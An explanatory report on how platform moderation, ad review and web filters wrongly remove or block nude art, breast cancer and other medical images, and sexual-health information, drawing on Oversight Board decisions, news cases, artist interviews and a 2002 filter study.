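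The improved method uses the same ten phrases for every picture and no captions, titles or artists' names, so everything that distinguishes one picture from another comes from the pixels. Although the paper presents the improvement as a benefit of combining images with text, the result suggests that pictures contain more usable evidence than the older classifiers extracted, which weakens the paper's conclusion about visual information. A filter that also used museum captions might do better still, but Riccio and colleagues did not test one.

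A model may recognise that an image shows a work of art and still flag it for nudity. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), a paper on removing concepts such as nudity from image generators, includes a sample verdict from an automated judge. The judge correctly described a white statue of a nude woman, noted the visible breasts and buttocks, and recorded a violation of the policy on nudity and sexual content. This is a single example, so it does not show how often this happens.

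Whether a model is wrong to flag a marble Venus depends on the policy it is applying. The Bluesky definition that Majumdar and colleagues gave to their models applies the label "nudity" to depictions of the body without sexual intent, expressly including artistic and editorial ones, so flagging the statue would be correct. It would be an error under a policy with an exception for sculpture. Results for current models on art are therefore hard to compare unless the models are given the same rule.

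### Statues, paintings and photographs on Facebook and Instagram

Individual cases show what happens on the platforms themselves, but they rarely show whether a machine made the decision. In the cases below, the company either did not explain how it reached its decision or admitted a mistake without saying whether a person or a machine had made it.

The clearest enforcement error involved the Venus of Willendorf, an 11-centimetre limestone figure of a woman that is about 30,000 years old. Facebook's written rule already allowed photographs of sculptures, but in December 2017 an Italian activist, Laura Ghianda, complained that Facebook had taken down her picture of the figure. Dawson (2018) reported in *Facebook censors 30,000 year-old Venus of Willendorf as 'pornographic'* that four attempts to appeal failed. The Natural History Museum in Vienna, which owns the figure, protested in January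 2018, and its director said that no visitor had ever complained about the nudity.

Facebook apologised in early March, but oddly described the picture as an advertisement. A spokeswoman told the news agency AFP that the company's advertising policies forbid nudity but make an exception for statues, and that "the ad with this image should have been approved", according to NDTV. Business Insider's *An art museum attacked Facebook for banning a photo* repeated Facebook's claim that Ghianda had tried to run an advertisement. Hyperallergic's *Facebook Censored a Stone Age Nude Sculpture, Venus of Willendorf* (2018) suggested that the company had mistaken an ordinary post for one. By Facebook's own account, the picture was allowed in either case.

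In April 2017, Instagram removed three photographs that the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston had posted to promote an exhibition on the American photographer Imogen Cunningham. Two were by Cunningham, including *Triangles*, a 1920s close-up in which a woman's breast becomes an almost abstract shape. The third, by Judy Dater, shows the 91-year-old Cunningham coming upon a nude model beside a tree. According to Fortune's *Instagram Bans Photography Snaps by Boston’s Museum of Fine Arts* (2017), Instagram's guidelines banned photographs of nudity even if they were "artistic or creative in nature", but allowed nudity in paintings and sculptures. The removals were probably correct under that rule, whether a person or a program made them. Like O'Connor, the museum objected to the rule itself. Its curator of photographs, Karen Haas, said she had thought the fight to have photography accepted as fine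 art was long over.

Instagram has made exceptions to its ban on nude art photographs but has not added them to the written rule. In 2021 it removed the poster for Pedro Almodóvar's film *Parallel Mothers*, which shows a nipple with a drop of milk, made to look like a weeping eye. After widespread criticism, Instagram restored the poster and said it allowed nudity where there was "clear artistic context". Don't Delete Art's *Censored, from the Archives* objects that Instagram has never explained how a photographer can show such context and seems to grant the exception only to well-known work. Lesser-known photographers cannot tell from the rule whether an appeal might succeed.

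In February 2024, the Vagina Museum in London, which teaches the public about gynaecological anatomy, posted a screenshot of a notice listing several of its posts that Instagram had flagged. The museum said they were all historic paintings of models with pubic hair. Instagram then removed the screenshot, and staff lost access to the account, which had more than 200,000 followers. Within about a day, Instagram told Museums + Heritage Advisor (2024) that it had removed the screenshot in error, and the museum regained access.

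Instagram's admission covered only the screenshot, not the flags on the paintings, even though its rule permitted the paintings. The museum said it usually appeals such flags and Instagram then quietly restores the posts. Nobody outside the company counts those reversals, and the public learned of this dispute because the usual appeal was unavailable.

### Account closures without a proven cause

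When a platform closes a whole account, it may be impossible to prove that nudity was the reason. In 2011, Facebook closed the account of a Paris schoolteacher, Frédéric Durand-Baïssas, a few hours after he posted Gustave Courbet's *The Origin of the World*, an 1866 painting of a woman's genitals. He sued, asking for €20,000 and the return of his account. Facebook argued that only Californian courts could hear the case, and he spent years establishing that French courts could.

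In March 2018 a Paris court ruled that Facebook had broken its contract with a user by closing his account without reasonable notice or a stated reason. However, the court called his claim that a Courbet painting was the cause "unfounded", according to *French court makes mixed ruling in Courbet ‘censorship’ case* (Stapley-Brown, 2018). An AFP report, *French court throws out Facebook 'censorship' case* (2018), quoted the court as finding that the evidence did not prove the connection "with the necessary rigour". The court awarded no damages, partly because he had been able to open a new account the same day. His lawyer complained to Sotto, of the Associated Press, that the judges had not addressed the difference between art and pornography. The dispute ended in 2019, when Facebook agreed to give an undisclosed sum to a street art association (Harris, 2019, *Long-running Facebook battle over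 censored Courbet painting gets happy ending*).

The court never established why Facebook closed the account or whether software was involved, so the case does not prove that Facebook's filters cannot recognise a Courbet, though people often cite it as proof. If the painting was the reason, the rule was probably at fault, since Facebook's written exception for art came later. Phaidon's *Facebook censors The Venus of Willendorf* dates that exception to 2015, and Dawson quoted it two weeks before the 2018 judgment, although some accounts say that Facebook introduced it in response to the judgment. Durand-Baïssas has since posted the painting on his new account, and Facebook has left it up.

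A similar dispute is now under way in Spain. Emma Shapiro, an American artist living there, collects photographs of women's nipples and has them made into stickers, which people put up in public places. Meta suspended her project's Instagram account after she posted a short video of a metal pole covered in the stickers. She appealed, and the next day, 8 December 2025, Meta permanently deleted the account. It cited "account integrity", a category that normally covers spam and impersonation, according to *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account* (Dawson, 2026).

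Shapiro's lawyers have complained to the Spanish regulator under the European Union's Digital Services Act, arguing that Meta did not give sufficiently clear reasons for its decision or an effective way to contest it. As of July 2026, the regulator had not made its initial assessment. Dawson writes that account deletions have increased since Meta began to automate moderation, but this doesn't establish what happened to Shapiro's account. The written rule doesn't settle this either, because a photograph of a nipple on a sticker in the street could count as a photograph, an artwork or a protest, and Meta did not say that nudity was the problem. Shapiro is also one of the artists behind Don't Delete Art, which supplied the censored works for Riccio and colleagues' test.

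### Art that stays up but loses its audience

The Leopold Museum in Vienna owns a large collection of work by Egon Schiele, an Austrian painter known for angular, often sexual nudes. In June 2024 the museum told its followers that Meta had repeatedly restricted the museum's account in recent weeks and had suggested that it remove the images in question. The museum refused to remove them.

Pia Semorad, the Leopold Museum's social media manager, described Instagram's restrictions in *Meta's digital censorship targets art from the Leopold Museum in Vienna* (Granda, 2024). Instagram reviewed a flagged picture for about 24 hours, and during that time showed it only to people who already followed the museum. The same post could go through review several times. In serious cases, people could not find the museum even by searching for its name. Most of the affected works showed female nudity or homosexual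 themes. The problem became persistent only at the end of 2023.

Meta responded by citing its guideline that allows nudity in photographs of paintings. Under that guideline, most of the works should have stayed up, and most apparently did. But a post that complies with it can still lose most of its audience, because Instagram has separate guidelines for what it recommends to people who do not follow an account. Meta did not address those guidelines, so it is unclear whether the Leopold Museum suffered enforcement errors or the correct application of a stricter rule. Semorad blamed an automated system that cannot tell paintings from photographs. The repeated reviews make automation plausible, but she also said that the pictures were "reported", which could mean that users had complained.

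Early in 2024, Kravets Wehby Gallery in New York posted a cropped detail of Alexandra Rubinstein's *The Venus Trap*, a painting of a nude man, to invite people to an exhibition. Instagram immediately warned that the post could limit the gallery's reach among people who did not follow it. When the gallery's owner posted the same detail on his personal account, Meta removed it at once, according to Hyperallergic's *Instagram Censors NYC Art Show About the Nude Body*. The speed strongly suggests that software made the decision, since a person would have needed time to look at the image. Meta's rule for paintings gives no obvious reason to treat the two accounts differently, and the company did not respond to questions.

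Demotion is harder to contest than removal because the artist may not know it has happened. One artist Riccio interviewed compared it to purgatory, in which ten followers see a post that would once have reached thousands. Reversal rates also leave out unnoticed demotions because artists don't appeal them.

### Vienna's OnlyFans account

In September 2021 the Vienna Tourist Board opened an account on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography, to show works from the city's museums that other platforms had rejected or were likely to reject. Facebook and Instagram had refused a short video featuring Koloman Moser's *Liebespaar*, a painting of two half-naked lovers, as "potentially pornographic". TikTok had suspended the Albertina museum's account over photographs by Nobuyoshi Araki showing a woman's breast. The faults differed because Facebook and Instagram allowed painted nudes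 at the time, whereas TikTok, LAist reported, banned nudity and said only that it might make exceptions for artistic content.

In 2018, advertising regulators in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had also refused to let Vienna's tourist board show Schiele's nudes on posters, according to the Taipei Times (2021). People made those decisions, so replacing a classifier with a human reviewer would not have helped. The board got the posters approved by covering the bodies with banners reading "Sorry — 100 years old but still too daring today".

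The OnlyFans account brought the museums a lot of publicity, but it was a poor model for living artists. The Art Newspaper (2021) noted that it featured only famous men, such as Schiele, Modigliani and Titian, along with antiquities. A year later, Surface's *Should Artists Facing Censorship Head to OnlyFans?* found that artists were still hesitant to join the platform. Appearing on a pornographic site doesn't threaten Titian's reputation, but two of the artists Riccio interviewed worried that viewers who found their work there would assume it was sexual.

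### How artists change their work

Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver (2024), in *Exposed or Erased*, interviewed 14 artists and others working in the visual arts who had all experienced censorship online. Riccio (2025), in *Human aesthetics under the representational power of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the interviews in more detail. Each lasted about an hour. The participants had ties to nine countries, mostly Western, and eight of them were recruited through Don't Delete Art.

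A photographer who had sold work through Instagram lost that source of income, saying, "Instagram was my way of doing business and I had to stop". Participants also knew of institutions that had turned artists down for residencies or prizes because the institutions could not promote nudes online, and one participant warns residency programmes about this when applying. A filter can therefore affect an artist's career without blocking any of the artist's posts.

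More than half of the artists had given up part of their practice to avoid trouble. Some moved away from photography, others from full figures to portraits. One painter who had moved away from nudes said, "It's like the media is inside my mind now". Four criticised the usual precautions of blurring, cropping or pixelating a picture because they thought these ruined it or changed its meaning. Half had also used their frustration creatively, for instance by inventing ways to cover a body that complied with the nudity rule while mocking it, but most did not think this justified the rule.

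The interviews are good evidence of how censorship can affect an artist, but not of how often it does. Riccio and colleagues recruited people who had experienced censorship, mostly through a group that campaigns against it, so "more than half" is not a rate for all artists who work with nudity. The interviews also cannot establish what caused a removal. All but one participant said they did not understand why platforms had censored their work, and five suspected that hostile users had reported it.

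The Canadian painter Kit King makes oil paintings so realistic that they can pass for photographs. She told the Center for Art Law in 2019 that Facebook and Instagram had taken down her nudes, even after she added black bars and blurring, although both platforms allowed painted nudes. They also removed every post promoting one of her solo exhibitions and temporarily banned her. No one came to the exhibition, and she lost eight months' work and thousands of dollars in shipping costs. King did not say whether software had made the decisions. Don't Delete Art reports that platforms often mistake hyperrealistic paintings for forbidden photographs, so an exception for paintings gives the least protection to painters whose work looks most like photography.

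No published error rate includes self-censorship, since a picture that an artist never posts cannot be a false positive. Researchers have also self-censored. *Polytropos* (2026), a study of how AI models describe museum objects, used the collections of the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. The researchers screened the catalogue records for words associated with nudity and violence before using them, so that image generators would refuse fewer requests. They made an exception for historical East Asian arms and armour.

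## Breastfeeding, cancer checks and other medical images

Meta's exception for medical images, unlike its exception for art, covers photographs of real people. Its written rules therefore allow a charity to post photographs of breast cancer symptoms, whereas the art exception did not cover the Museum of Fine Arts' Cunningham photographs. Meta has still removed such medical posts, but it later admitted that many of the removals were mistakes, which makes the fault easier to identify than in most of the art cases.

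### The Oversight Board's first breast cancer case

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture for "Pink October", an annual breast cancer awareness campaign. The picture had a title in Portuguese explaining its purpose and eight photographs of symptoms, with descriptions such as "ripples" and "wounds" underneath. Five of the photographs showed bare female nipples, and in the other three the nipples were out of shot or covered by a hand. The user added no caption, so the only context was in the picture itself.

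A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post, according to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. The user appealed to Facebook, as Meta was then called, without success. The appeal may never have been read by a person, because the company had cut back human review during the pandemic. The user then appealed to the Board, which accepted the case on 1 December. Facebook restored the post within days and said it had learned of the mistake only through the Board.

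Facebook's nudity standard, which also applied to Instagram, explicitly allowed bare female nipples for "breast cancer awareness". But Instagram also had its own shorter guidelines, which mentioned mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but not breast cancer awareness. The removal notice cited these guidelines, which did not explain that Facebook's standard took precedence, so a user who checked the removal against the cited rule would have concluded that the company was right.

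Facebook asked the Board to drop the case, since the post was back up. The Board refused, partly because the post had been restored too late for the campaign it was made for. On 28 January 2021 it overturned the removal and called automated enforcement without safeguards a disproportionate way to police adult nudity. It accepted that software may need to act quickly against child abuse images and non-consensual intimate imagery. In those cases, it said, the company should apply the rules written for that content and tell the user that it has done so.

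The Oversight Board recommended that Facebook:

- improve its detection of text inside images, so that it does not wrongly flag breast cancer posts;
- tell users which specific rule they broke and whether software made the decision;
- let users appeal automated nudity removals to a person;
- regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals;
- publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the share that reviewers reversed;
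- rewrite Instagram's guidelines to mention breast cancer awareness and to say which rules take precedence.

Meta rewrote its nudity guidelines and improved its detection, but it declined to guarantee a human appeal and, in the Board's view, never addressed the audit.

### Meta's repair, and two figures from 2023

The Board thought the software had failed because it did not recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. Meta disagreed, replying that its model took text into account. The company said it could not train the model to allow every image with those words, because some people add them to forbidden pictures to get past the filter.

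Meta's explanation was that breast cancer posts are very rare on Instagram compared with nudity that breaks the rules, so the model has few examples to learn from. Suppose that of every 1,000 training pictures with a bare nipple, 998 break the rules and two are about breast cancer. A model that flags all 1,000 is right 99.8% of the time but wrong about every breast cancer picture. Meta also said that it typically lets software remove posts only once the software is at least as accurate as human reviewers. If Meta compares accuracy across all nudity, a model could meet that standard and still fail on breast cancer pictures.

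The disagreement affects the remedy. If the software missed the words, better text recognition would be enough. If it read them but gave them little weight, it needs other evidence, or a person has to decide. Meta used all three remedies. In July 2021, the company deployed better recognition of text about breast cancer, according to its *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025). It also added a health-content classifier, which checks the image itself for signs of a medical subject.

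Both additions send human reviewers some posts that the nudity system would previously have removed. Neither clears a post automatically. This partly addresses evasion, because writing "breast cancer" on a pornographic picture only gets it reviewed.

The Oversight Board's *Q1 2023 Transparency Report* (2023) gives Meta's figures for the effect. The improved text recognition helped to send an additional 2,500 posts to human review between 25 February and 27 March 2023. After Meta had added the health-content classifier, the enhancements helped to send an additional 1,000 posts to human review between 21 March and 18 April 2023.

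These are counts of posts sent to a reviewer. Some may have broken the rule, and reviewers may have wrongly removed some of the others. Meta did not publish the total number of breast cancer posts, or how many its software still removed without review, so nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate from before or after the repair. Neither period was near October, when campaigners post most about breast cancer. If the first period was typical, the old system would have removed about 30,000 such posts a year without review, though an unknown share of them would have broken the rule.

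The Board has since added the two figures together but has described the total inconsistently. The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) says the classifiers kept 3,500 breast cancer posts from automatic removal over two 30-day periods. The Oversight Board's *Educational posts about ovulation* (2023) gives the same total for a single 30-day period. The two periods overlap by a week and together cover about seven and a half weeks. If Meta counted the same post in both periods, the total includes it twice.

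### Fifteen wrongful removals in late 2024

More than three years after the repair, Meta removed 15 posts about breast cancer that its rule allowed. Users in eleven countries had published them in October and November 2024, nine on Instagram and six on Facebook. The Oversight Board's decision *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (15 May 2025) divides them into three groups.

| Type of image | Posts | What the posts were for | Why Meta later accepted them |
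|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings of symptoms, with visible nipples | 6 | Encouraging readers to examine themselves and see a doctor about anything unusual | They were cartoon images that explained symptoms |
| Mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos | 5 | Sharing positive messages about recovery and cosmetic surgery | The nipples appeared in a mastectomy context |
| Photographs with visible nipples | 4 | Telling the stories of people with breast cancer | The context was medical, educational or awareness-raising |

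Meta confirmed in *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) that it had removed all 15 pieces of content in error. It restored them only after the Board pointed them out.

The drawings are the most surprising group. The nudity rule covers digital images as well as photographs, so a drawing of a breast also needs the medical exception, but a cartoon with written instructions for finding a lump should be one of the easier cases. The tattoos pose a different difficulty, because a tattoo artist who recreates a nipple after surgery is trying to make it look real. For the four photographs, much of the evidence of a medical purpose was in the captions and hashtags.

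It is unclear whether software or people removed these posts. Human reviewers could have made some of the mistakes, since the repair sends more doubtful posts to them. The Board still argued that a guaranteed appeal to a human reviewer might have caught the mistakes.

The Board published the 15 cases as a *summary decision*, a short form it uses only when Meta has already admitted a mistake. All 15 therefore had to be reversals, so they don't measure how often Meta is wrong, either. They do show that the repair left errors on both platforms and with every kind of image in the table.

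The errors seem to have continued. In its open letter *Add your name* (2026), the British charity Breast Cancer Now says that Meta deleted its posts or hid them behind a warning during October 2026, and that other breast cancer charities had the same experience. It describes one affected image as a simple illustration of the signs of breast cancer. The letter does not give the number of posts deleted or hidden.

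### Ovulation and self-examination

Other summary decisions concern less familiar medical subjects. In March 2023, Meta removed two posts about cervical mucus, which changes during the menstrual cycle and helps some women work out when they are fertile. One was a labelled photograph of four types of mucus. A user in the United States had posted it in a Facebook group for women in Pakistan with reproductive illnesses, in reply to someone's questions about fertility and discharge. The other was an Instagram video of mucus on a person's fingers over a sink, with a long explanation in Spanish.

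Neither post centred on a naked body, but Meta's nudity standard also covers the by-products of sexual activity, which may include vaginal secretions. The standard makes an exception for medical contexts. Meta's automated systems had reported each post once. It is unclear from the Board's account whether a person then approved the removals, but Meta accepted that both were mistakes.

In April 2014, a Facebook user in Spain posted an animated video on how to examine one's breasts for cancer. It showed a drawn breast and had fewer than 500 views. Meta removed it nine years later and restored it after the Oversight Board intervened, according to the Board's *Breast Self-Exam*. The user remarked that "if they were male breasts, nothing would have happened", and Meta's rule did treat male and female breasts differently.

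Meta also removed illustrated infographics on checking one's testicles for lumps, five years after a British cancer survivor posted them in April 2019. According to the Oversight Board's *Testicular Cancer Self-Check Infographics*, the man said the pictures were clearly medical, and Meta eventually agreed.

The Board could not find out why either post had been removed after so long. Meta may have found them by searching old posts for matches to images in its banks, as it did with the Colombian police cartoon, by running a new classifier over old posts, or through a complaint from another user. Meta can remove a health post that has been up for years even if neither the post nor the relevant exception has changed.

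### Breastfeeding, from attachment to context

Facebook began banning breastfeeding photographs as early as 2008, and mothers protested in one of the first public disputes about its nudity rules. In 2012, Facebook clarified that a breast was acceptable if a baby was attached to it, according to The Swaddle's *Women’s Sexual Health Ads Were Censored on Facebook, Finds Report*.

In March 2015, Facebook published more detailed standards, promising to "always allow" photographs of women "actively engaged in breastfeeding" and of breasts with mastectomy scars. Quartz's *Facebook redefines nudity to exclude breastfeeding shots* quoted company executives as saying that the policies themselves were not changing and that people had asked for more clarity. Quartz also reported that people made every removal decision, which was no longer true by the time of the Brazilian case.

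Because of the word "actively", a literal reading of the promise excluded a photograph taken just after the baby lets go, even though it shows the same breast. The promise also did not clearly cover a photograph of a woman using a breast pump, or a picture of a cracked nipple that a mother posts to ask for advice. Instagram's guidelines used the same word until Meta revised them in response to the Board's 2021 decision. The new text allowed photographs "in the context of breastfeeding", birth and the moments after birth. Meta has since used similar wording in its nudity standard.

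This wording protects more mothers but is harder for software to apply. A classifier can learn to recognize a baby at a breast, but whether a picture is in the context of breastfeeding may depend on its caption, the group it appears in, or the previous picture in a series.

Recent complaints mostly concern advertising. The Independent's *Meta, Google accused of ‘censorship’ for blocking women’s health ads* reported in 2025 that Instagram had restricted a breastfeeding support app's advertisements because they showed a baby feeding. The app also could not use the word "nipple" in educational posts. Meta's advertising rules allow nipples in breastfeeding advertisements aimed at adults, so whether the restriction was an error depends partly on the audience the app's company had chosen. The story came from a group of women's health companies that were campaigning against the platforms, and it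 is not evidence of how often ordinary users have breastfeeding photographs removed.

### Anatomy drawings and the warning label

The Eve Appeal, a British charity for gynaecological cancers, posted an anatomical drawing of the vulva on Instagram with advice on the symptoms of vulval cancer. Meta removed the post and at first rejected the charity's appeal. Some weeks later it restored the post behind a filter that makes viewers press a button to see the picture. The BBC reported the case in October 2026, and twig24's *임신이 성적 단어?* (2026) summarised it in Korean. Meta did not comment on the drawing, but said it allows content about women's health and is working with organisations in the field to improve its systems.

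The removal of the charity's drawing was apparently an enforcement error. The filter on it, however, followed Meta's written standard, which requires a warning label on genitals shown in a medical context. A perfect classifier would therefore have prevented the removal but not the filter, because that fault lies in the rule.

In an open letter, Breast Cancer Now says it wants Meta to enforce its nudity policy sensibly, not ignore it, and also asks Meta to stop marking educational nudity as sensitive. The letter presents these as a single problem, but the second request would require changing the policy, which calls for a label on female nipples even in a guide to self-examination.

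There is a reasonable case for the label, since it keeps the information available and lets people who dislike nudity or are at work decide whether to see it. Breast Cancer Now's best argument against it concerns the people the charity most wants to reach. Many women, according to its letter, forget to check themselves or do not think they could get breast cancer. Someone already worried about a lump will probably press the button, but someone who has never thought about breast cancer has less reason to. The letter has no figures on how many viewers press the button, so it does not show how large this effect is.

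Restrictions on a whole account can do more damage than a label. Atalanta, the illustrator behind The Vulva Gallery, spent nine years on the project, which was Atalanta's main source of income. Britain's National Health Service and the reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood used the drawings in teaching. Instagram shut the account down, according to The Fuller Project. An account devoted to drawings of vulvas depends on the medical and educational exception for nearly everything it posts, so even a low error rate can add up to many violations on its record. If Meta wrongly removed 1% of an educator's 500 pictures, the account would have about five wrongful removals on its record.

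Some educators have changed what they show. Aziza Sesay, a doctor who teaches the public about gynaecological conditions, including cancer, uses a knitted model of a vulva so that she can describe symptoms accurately, according to Wood, a co-founder of the campaign group CensHERship. A knitted model can show where to look, but it is less useful for showing what a sore or a change in the skin looks like, which is often the purpose of a clinical photograph.

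The campaign group CensHERship surveyed about 200 health educators, medical providers, charities and companies in 2026. Of these, 96% said platforms had restricted their content in some way, and 65% said they censored themselves for fear of restrictions, up from 53% a year earlier. Some wrote "seggs" for "sex", and others avoided certain subjects. People who have had trouble with platforms are more likely to answer a campaign group's survey, so 96% is probably too high for the field as a whole. The figure covers words and advertisements as well as images. The rise in self-censorship is more informative if the group recruited similar people in both years.

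Politicians have begun to take up the complaint. Prince writes in *Big Tech is secretly censoring women's health* that the British Parliament's Women and Equalities Committee called in March 2026 for an end to "shadow banning", in which a platform quietly limits who sees a post. Prince works for Essity, a company that sells period products and has had its own advertisements blocked.

### Effects on health

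The argument for taking these errors seriously is that fewer people see a guide to symptoms when a filter removes it. Some people who miss it may then not check themselves or not recognise a symptom, see a doctor later, and have a worse chance of successful treatment. Breast Cancer Now supports parts of this argument. It says that people who check themselves find around two thirds of breast cancers in the United Kingdom, that fewer than half of British women check regularly, and that survival falls sharply when doctors diagnose the disease late.

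These figures do not establish that more checking would save lives. *A Letter About Breast Cancer Awareness and Support*, an article by the Canadian student Alana M, cites a 2024 study by Lavoue and colleagues that found no meaningful effect of breast self-examination on survival. It also cites a 2011 study in which people themselves noticed about a quarter of breast cancers as lumps. That share is much smaller than the charity's, though the two figures may count different things.

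Regular self-checks can find many cancers without helping people live longer. A woman who finds a lump during a monthly examination might otherwise have noticed it while washing a few weeks later, or a mammogram might have found it. To measure whether regular checks prevent deaths, researchers have to compare death rates among women who check regularly and similar women who do not.

The 2024 finding weakens the claim that blocking a guide to monthly self-examination causes deaths. It has less bearing on posts that teach people to recognise a symptom they already have. A woman called Sarah told Breast Cancer Now that she was diagnosed after noticing that her inverted nipple looked like a drawing on one of its posters. Wood told the BBC that she had met many people who first learned the symptoms of vulval cancer from The Eve Appeal's posts and then knew what to ask their doctors. Such accounts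 make it likely that these pictures sometimes help. They can't establish how often, because people who ignored a picture or never saw one have no such experience to report. Results for breast cancer also don't establish what effect self-examination guides have for testicular or vulval cancer.

Some of the losses are certain. The Brazilian post was missing during the campaign it was made for, The Vulva Gallery lost its audience, and users spent time on appeals that should have been unnecessary. To estimate the effect on health, a researcher would need to know how many people missed a post because it was removed, how many of them found the same information elsewhere, and how many delayed seeing a doctor as a result. View counts would be a poor substitute. The Spanish-language ovulation video had more than 25,000 views, while the photograph in the Facebook group had none, even though its author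 had posted it to answer another member's question.

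## Sexual-health education in web filters and advertising review

Web filters and advertising review can block sexual-health education without deciding whether an image shows nudity. Web filters sort whole sites into categories or search for forbidden words, so they can block a page about contraception that contains no pictures. Advertising review checks the text, the picture and the linked page against stricter rules than those for ordinary posts, and a reviewer can reject a health campaign because of one word.

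### Categories and keywords

Schools, libraries and internet providers usually buy a filter from a specialist company, which keeps a list of websites sorted into categories such as gambling, weapons or pornography. The buyer chooses which categories to block. When someone opens a page, the filter looks up the site's category and shows a block page if that category is blocked. Some filters also search the address or text for particular words, so they can block sites that nobody has categorised yet.

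If a filtering company puts a site in the wrong category, every school that blocks that category loses access to the site. The Markup (2024), an American news organisation that investigates technology, obtained records of blocked websites from 16 school districts in 11 states. The blocked sites included Planned Parenthood and the Trevor Project, which runs a suicide-prevention service for young LGBTQ+ people. The filters had classified LGBTQ+ resources as "human sexuality" or "sexual content". The first label is accurate, but a school that blocks everything under it blocks too much. The second suggests pornography, so a school that blocks it may not realise that it is also blocking these resources.

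Keyword rules fail differently, because they ignore a word's context. Béa Fertility, which sells home fertility kits, tried to add diagrams and instructions to its Amazon page. According to The Independent, it received an automatic rejection that read "These keywords violate our community guidelines: vagina". One of the graphics warned customers not to use the product within three months of vaginal or cervical surgery. Amazon replied that it had taken no action against the company's store or products over the word, and that it sells several products with "vagina" in the title. Neither point explains why the graphics were rejected. The company's co-founder told the news site Context that she had considered writing "birth canal" instead, but eventually left Amazon.

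Social media companies may use word lists too, though outsiders can only infer this from the results. The head of The Eve Appeal, a gynaecological cancer charity, told twig24 that some hashtags, including the one for vaginal cancer, did not come up in Instagram's search. A British MP said in a parliamentary debate in May 2026 that large platforms were suppressing words such as "tampon" (Hansard, 2026).

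### The 2002 study of filter settings

In December 2002, the medical journal JAMA published *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, in which Richardson, Resnick and colleagues measured how much health information web filters block. The Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health-policy organisation, published a longer report on the same work.

To imitate a teenager searching the internet, the researchers ran 24 searches on health topics and six for pornography. They sorted the 3,987 results into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others, and compiled a list of 586 leading health sites for teenagers. They then tested six filters common in schools and libraries, and one for home computers, at two or three levels of strictness. The Communication Initiative's *See No Evil*, a summary of the longer report, describes what each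 level covered.

| Setting | What the filter was told to block | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | Pornography only | 1.4% | 87% |
| Intermediate, modelled on one state-wide school network | Other topics as well, such as nudity, drugs and hate material | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | Anything a school or library might plausibly block, including tobacco, swimsuits and dating | 24% | 91% |

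If a filter with these average rates ran on all 3,053 health sites and 516 pornographic sites, moving from the loosest setting to the intermediate one would block about 15 more pornographic sites and 110 more health sites, or about seven health sites for each pornographic one. Moving to the strictest setting would block about five more pornographic sites and 580 more health sites, or over 100 for each. These ratios depend on rounding and on the mix of sites in the test, but the second step clearly blocks far more health sites per additional pornographic site than the first does.

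The filters blocked sexual-health sites more often than health sites in general. Even at the loosest setting, they blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up in searches such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". At the intermediate setting they blocked between 20% and 27%, depending on the term, according to PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002). At the loosest setting, 33% of the safe-sex sites were blocked by at least one filter, and at the strictest, 91% were. No single filter necessarily blocked close to 91%, but a charity with a safe-sex site could expect some schools' filters to keep pupils out.

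The stricter settings in this study mostly added new categories to block, rather than lowering a classifier's threshold. This probably explains why they caught so little extra pornography, which was already blocked at the loosest setting. A page about giving up smoking belongs in a tobacco category, so a filter that blocks it there is applying the school's settings correctly. Much of the rise from 1.4% to 24% is therefore likely to reflect overbroad rules. At the loosest setting, the filters were set to block only pornography, so every health site they blocked was an enforcement error.

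Richardson did not think filters had to be a serious obstacle. She told HealthDay that bad spelling and poorly organised web pages hindered health searches far more than filters did at their loosest settings. KFF's *See No Evil* (2002) likewise concluded that filters could block pornography without much loss of health information if schools and libraries avoided the strictest settings. The choice of product mattered less than the setting. At the loosest setting, the best filter blocked 0.6% of health sites and the worst blocked 2.3%.

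The study counted blocked sites and did not measure how many teenagers failed to find an answer. Someone who cannot open the first search result may find the same advice in the second, though Richardson told the Associated Press (2002) that not everyone would necessarily find the information another way. He added that the people least likely to have the internet at home were also at the highest risk of some of the illnesses. The percentages describe the software and websites of 2002, so they are not current error rates.

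### School filters and home filters since then

Under the Children's Internet Protection Act, passed in 2000, American schools that want federal discounts on internet access must keep pupils from seeing obscene images. The law does not require schools to block sex education, but a 2024 investigation by The Markup found districts blocking it along with LGBTQ+ resources, according to CalMatters (2025), which has since taken over The Markup.

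CalMatters also reported on a nationally representative survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology. About 70% of both teachers and students said filters made it harder to complete assignments. About half of the teachers said their schools blocked information about sexual orientation and reproductive health. These are teachers' impressions, and a teacher who found one page on contraception blocked could truthfully give the same answer as one who found them all blocked. The Markup's records are stronger evidence that particular sites were blocked, but they cover only the 16 districts that agreed to release them. The first six districts its reporter asked refused, citing cybersecurity.

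Three quarters of the teachers said students got round the filters. Elizabeth Laird, the survey's lead author, took this as a reason to ask whether the filters do more harm than good. Workarounds reduce both the benefit and the harm, though perhaps not equally. A pupil determined to watch pornography has a strong motive to find a workaround, whereas one with a passing question about contraception may give up at the block page. One student told CalMatters that she does her homework on her own laptop, away from the school's network, which is possible only for pupils who have one. She had been unable to read a Slate article on LGBTQ+ rights because her school blocked the whole magazine.

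British internet providers offer home filters. Top10VPN and Open Rights Group's *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms* (2019) used a public tool that checks whether providers block a given site and lets people report mistakes. After such reports, providers unblocked 98 sites for counselling, support and mental health, and more than 55 belonging to charities or other non-profits. The report also counted at least 59 sites on domestic violence or sexual abuse support. These figures count corrected mistakes and don't measure how often the filters make errors, and not all of the sites dealt with sexual health.

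The providers had cited the low number of complaints as a sign that overblocking was trivial. Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, replied that most site owners never complain because they do not suspect that a filter blocks their site. Richardson had noticed the same problem in 2002. *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information* (Woznicki, 2002) reports that she suggested a single website where health organisations could check whether any filter blocked them. One filter company answered that it already offered such a check for its own product.

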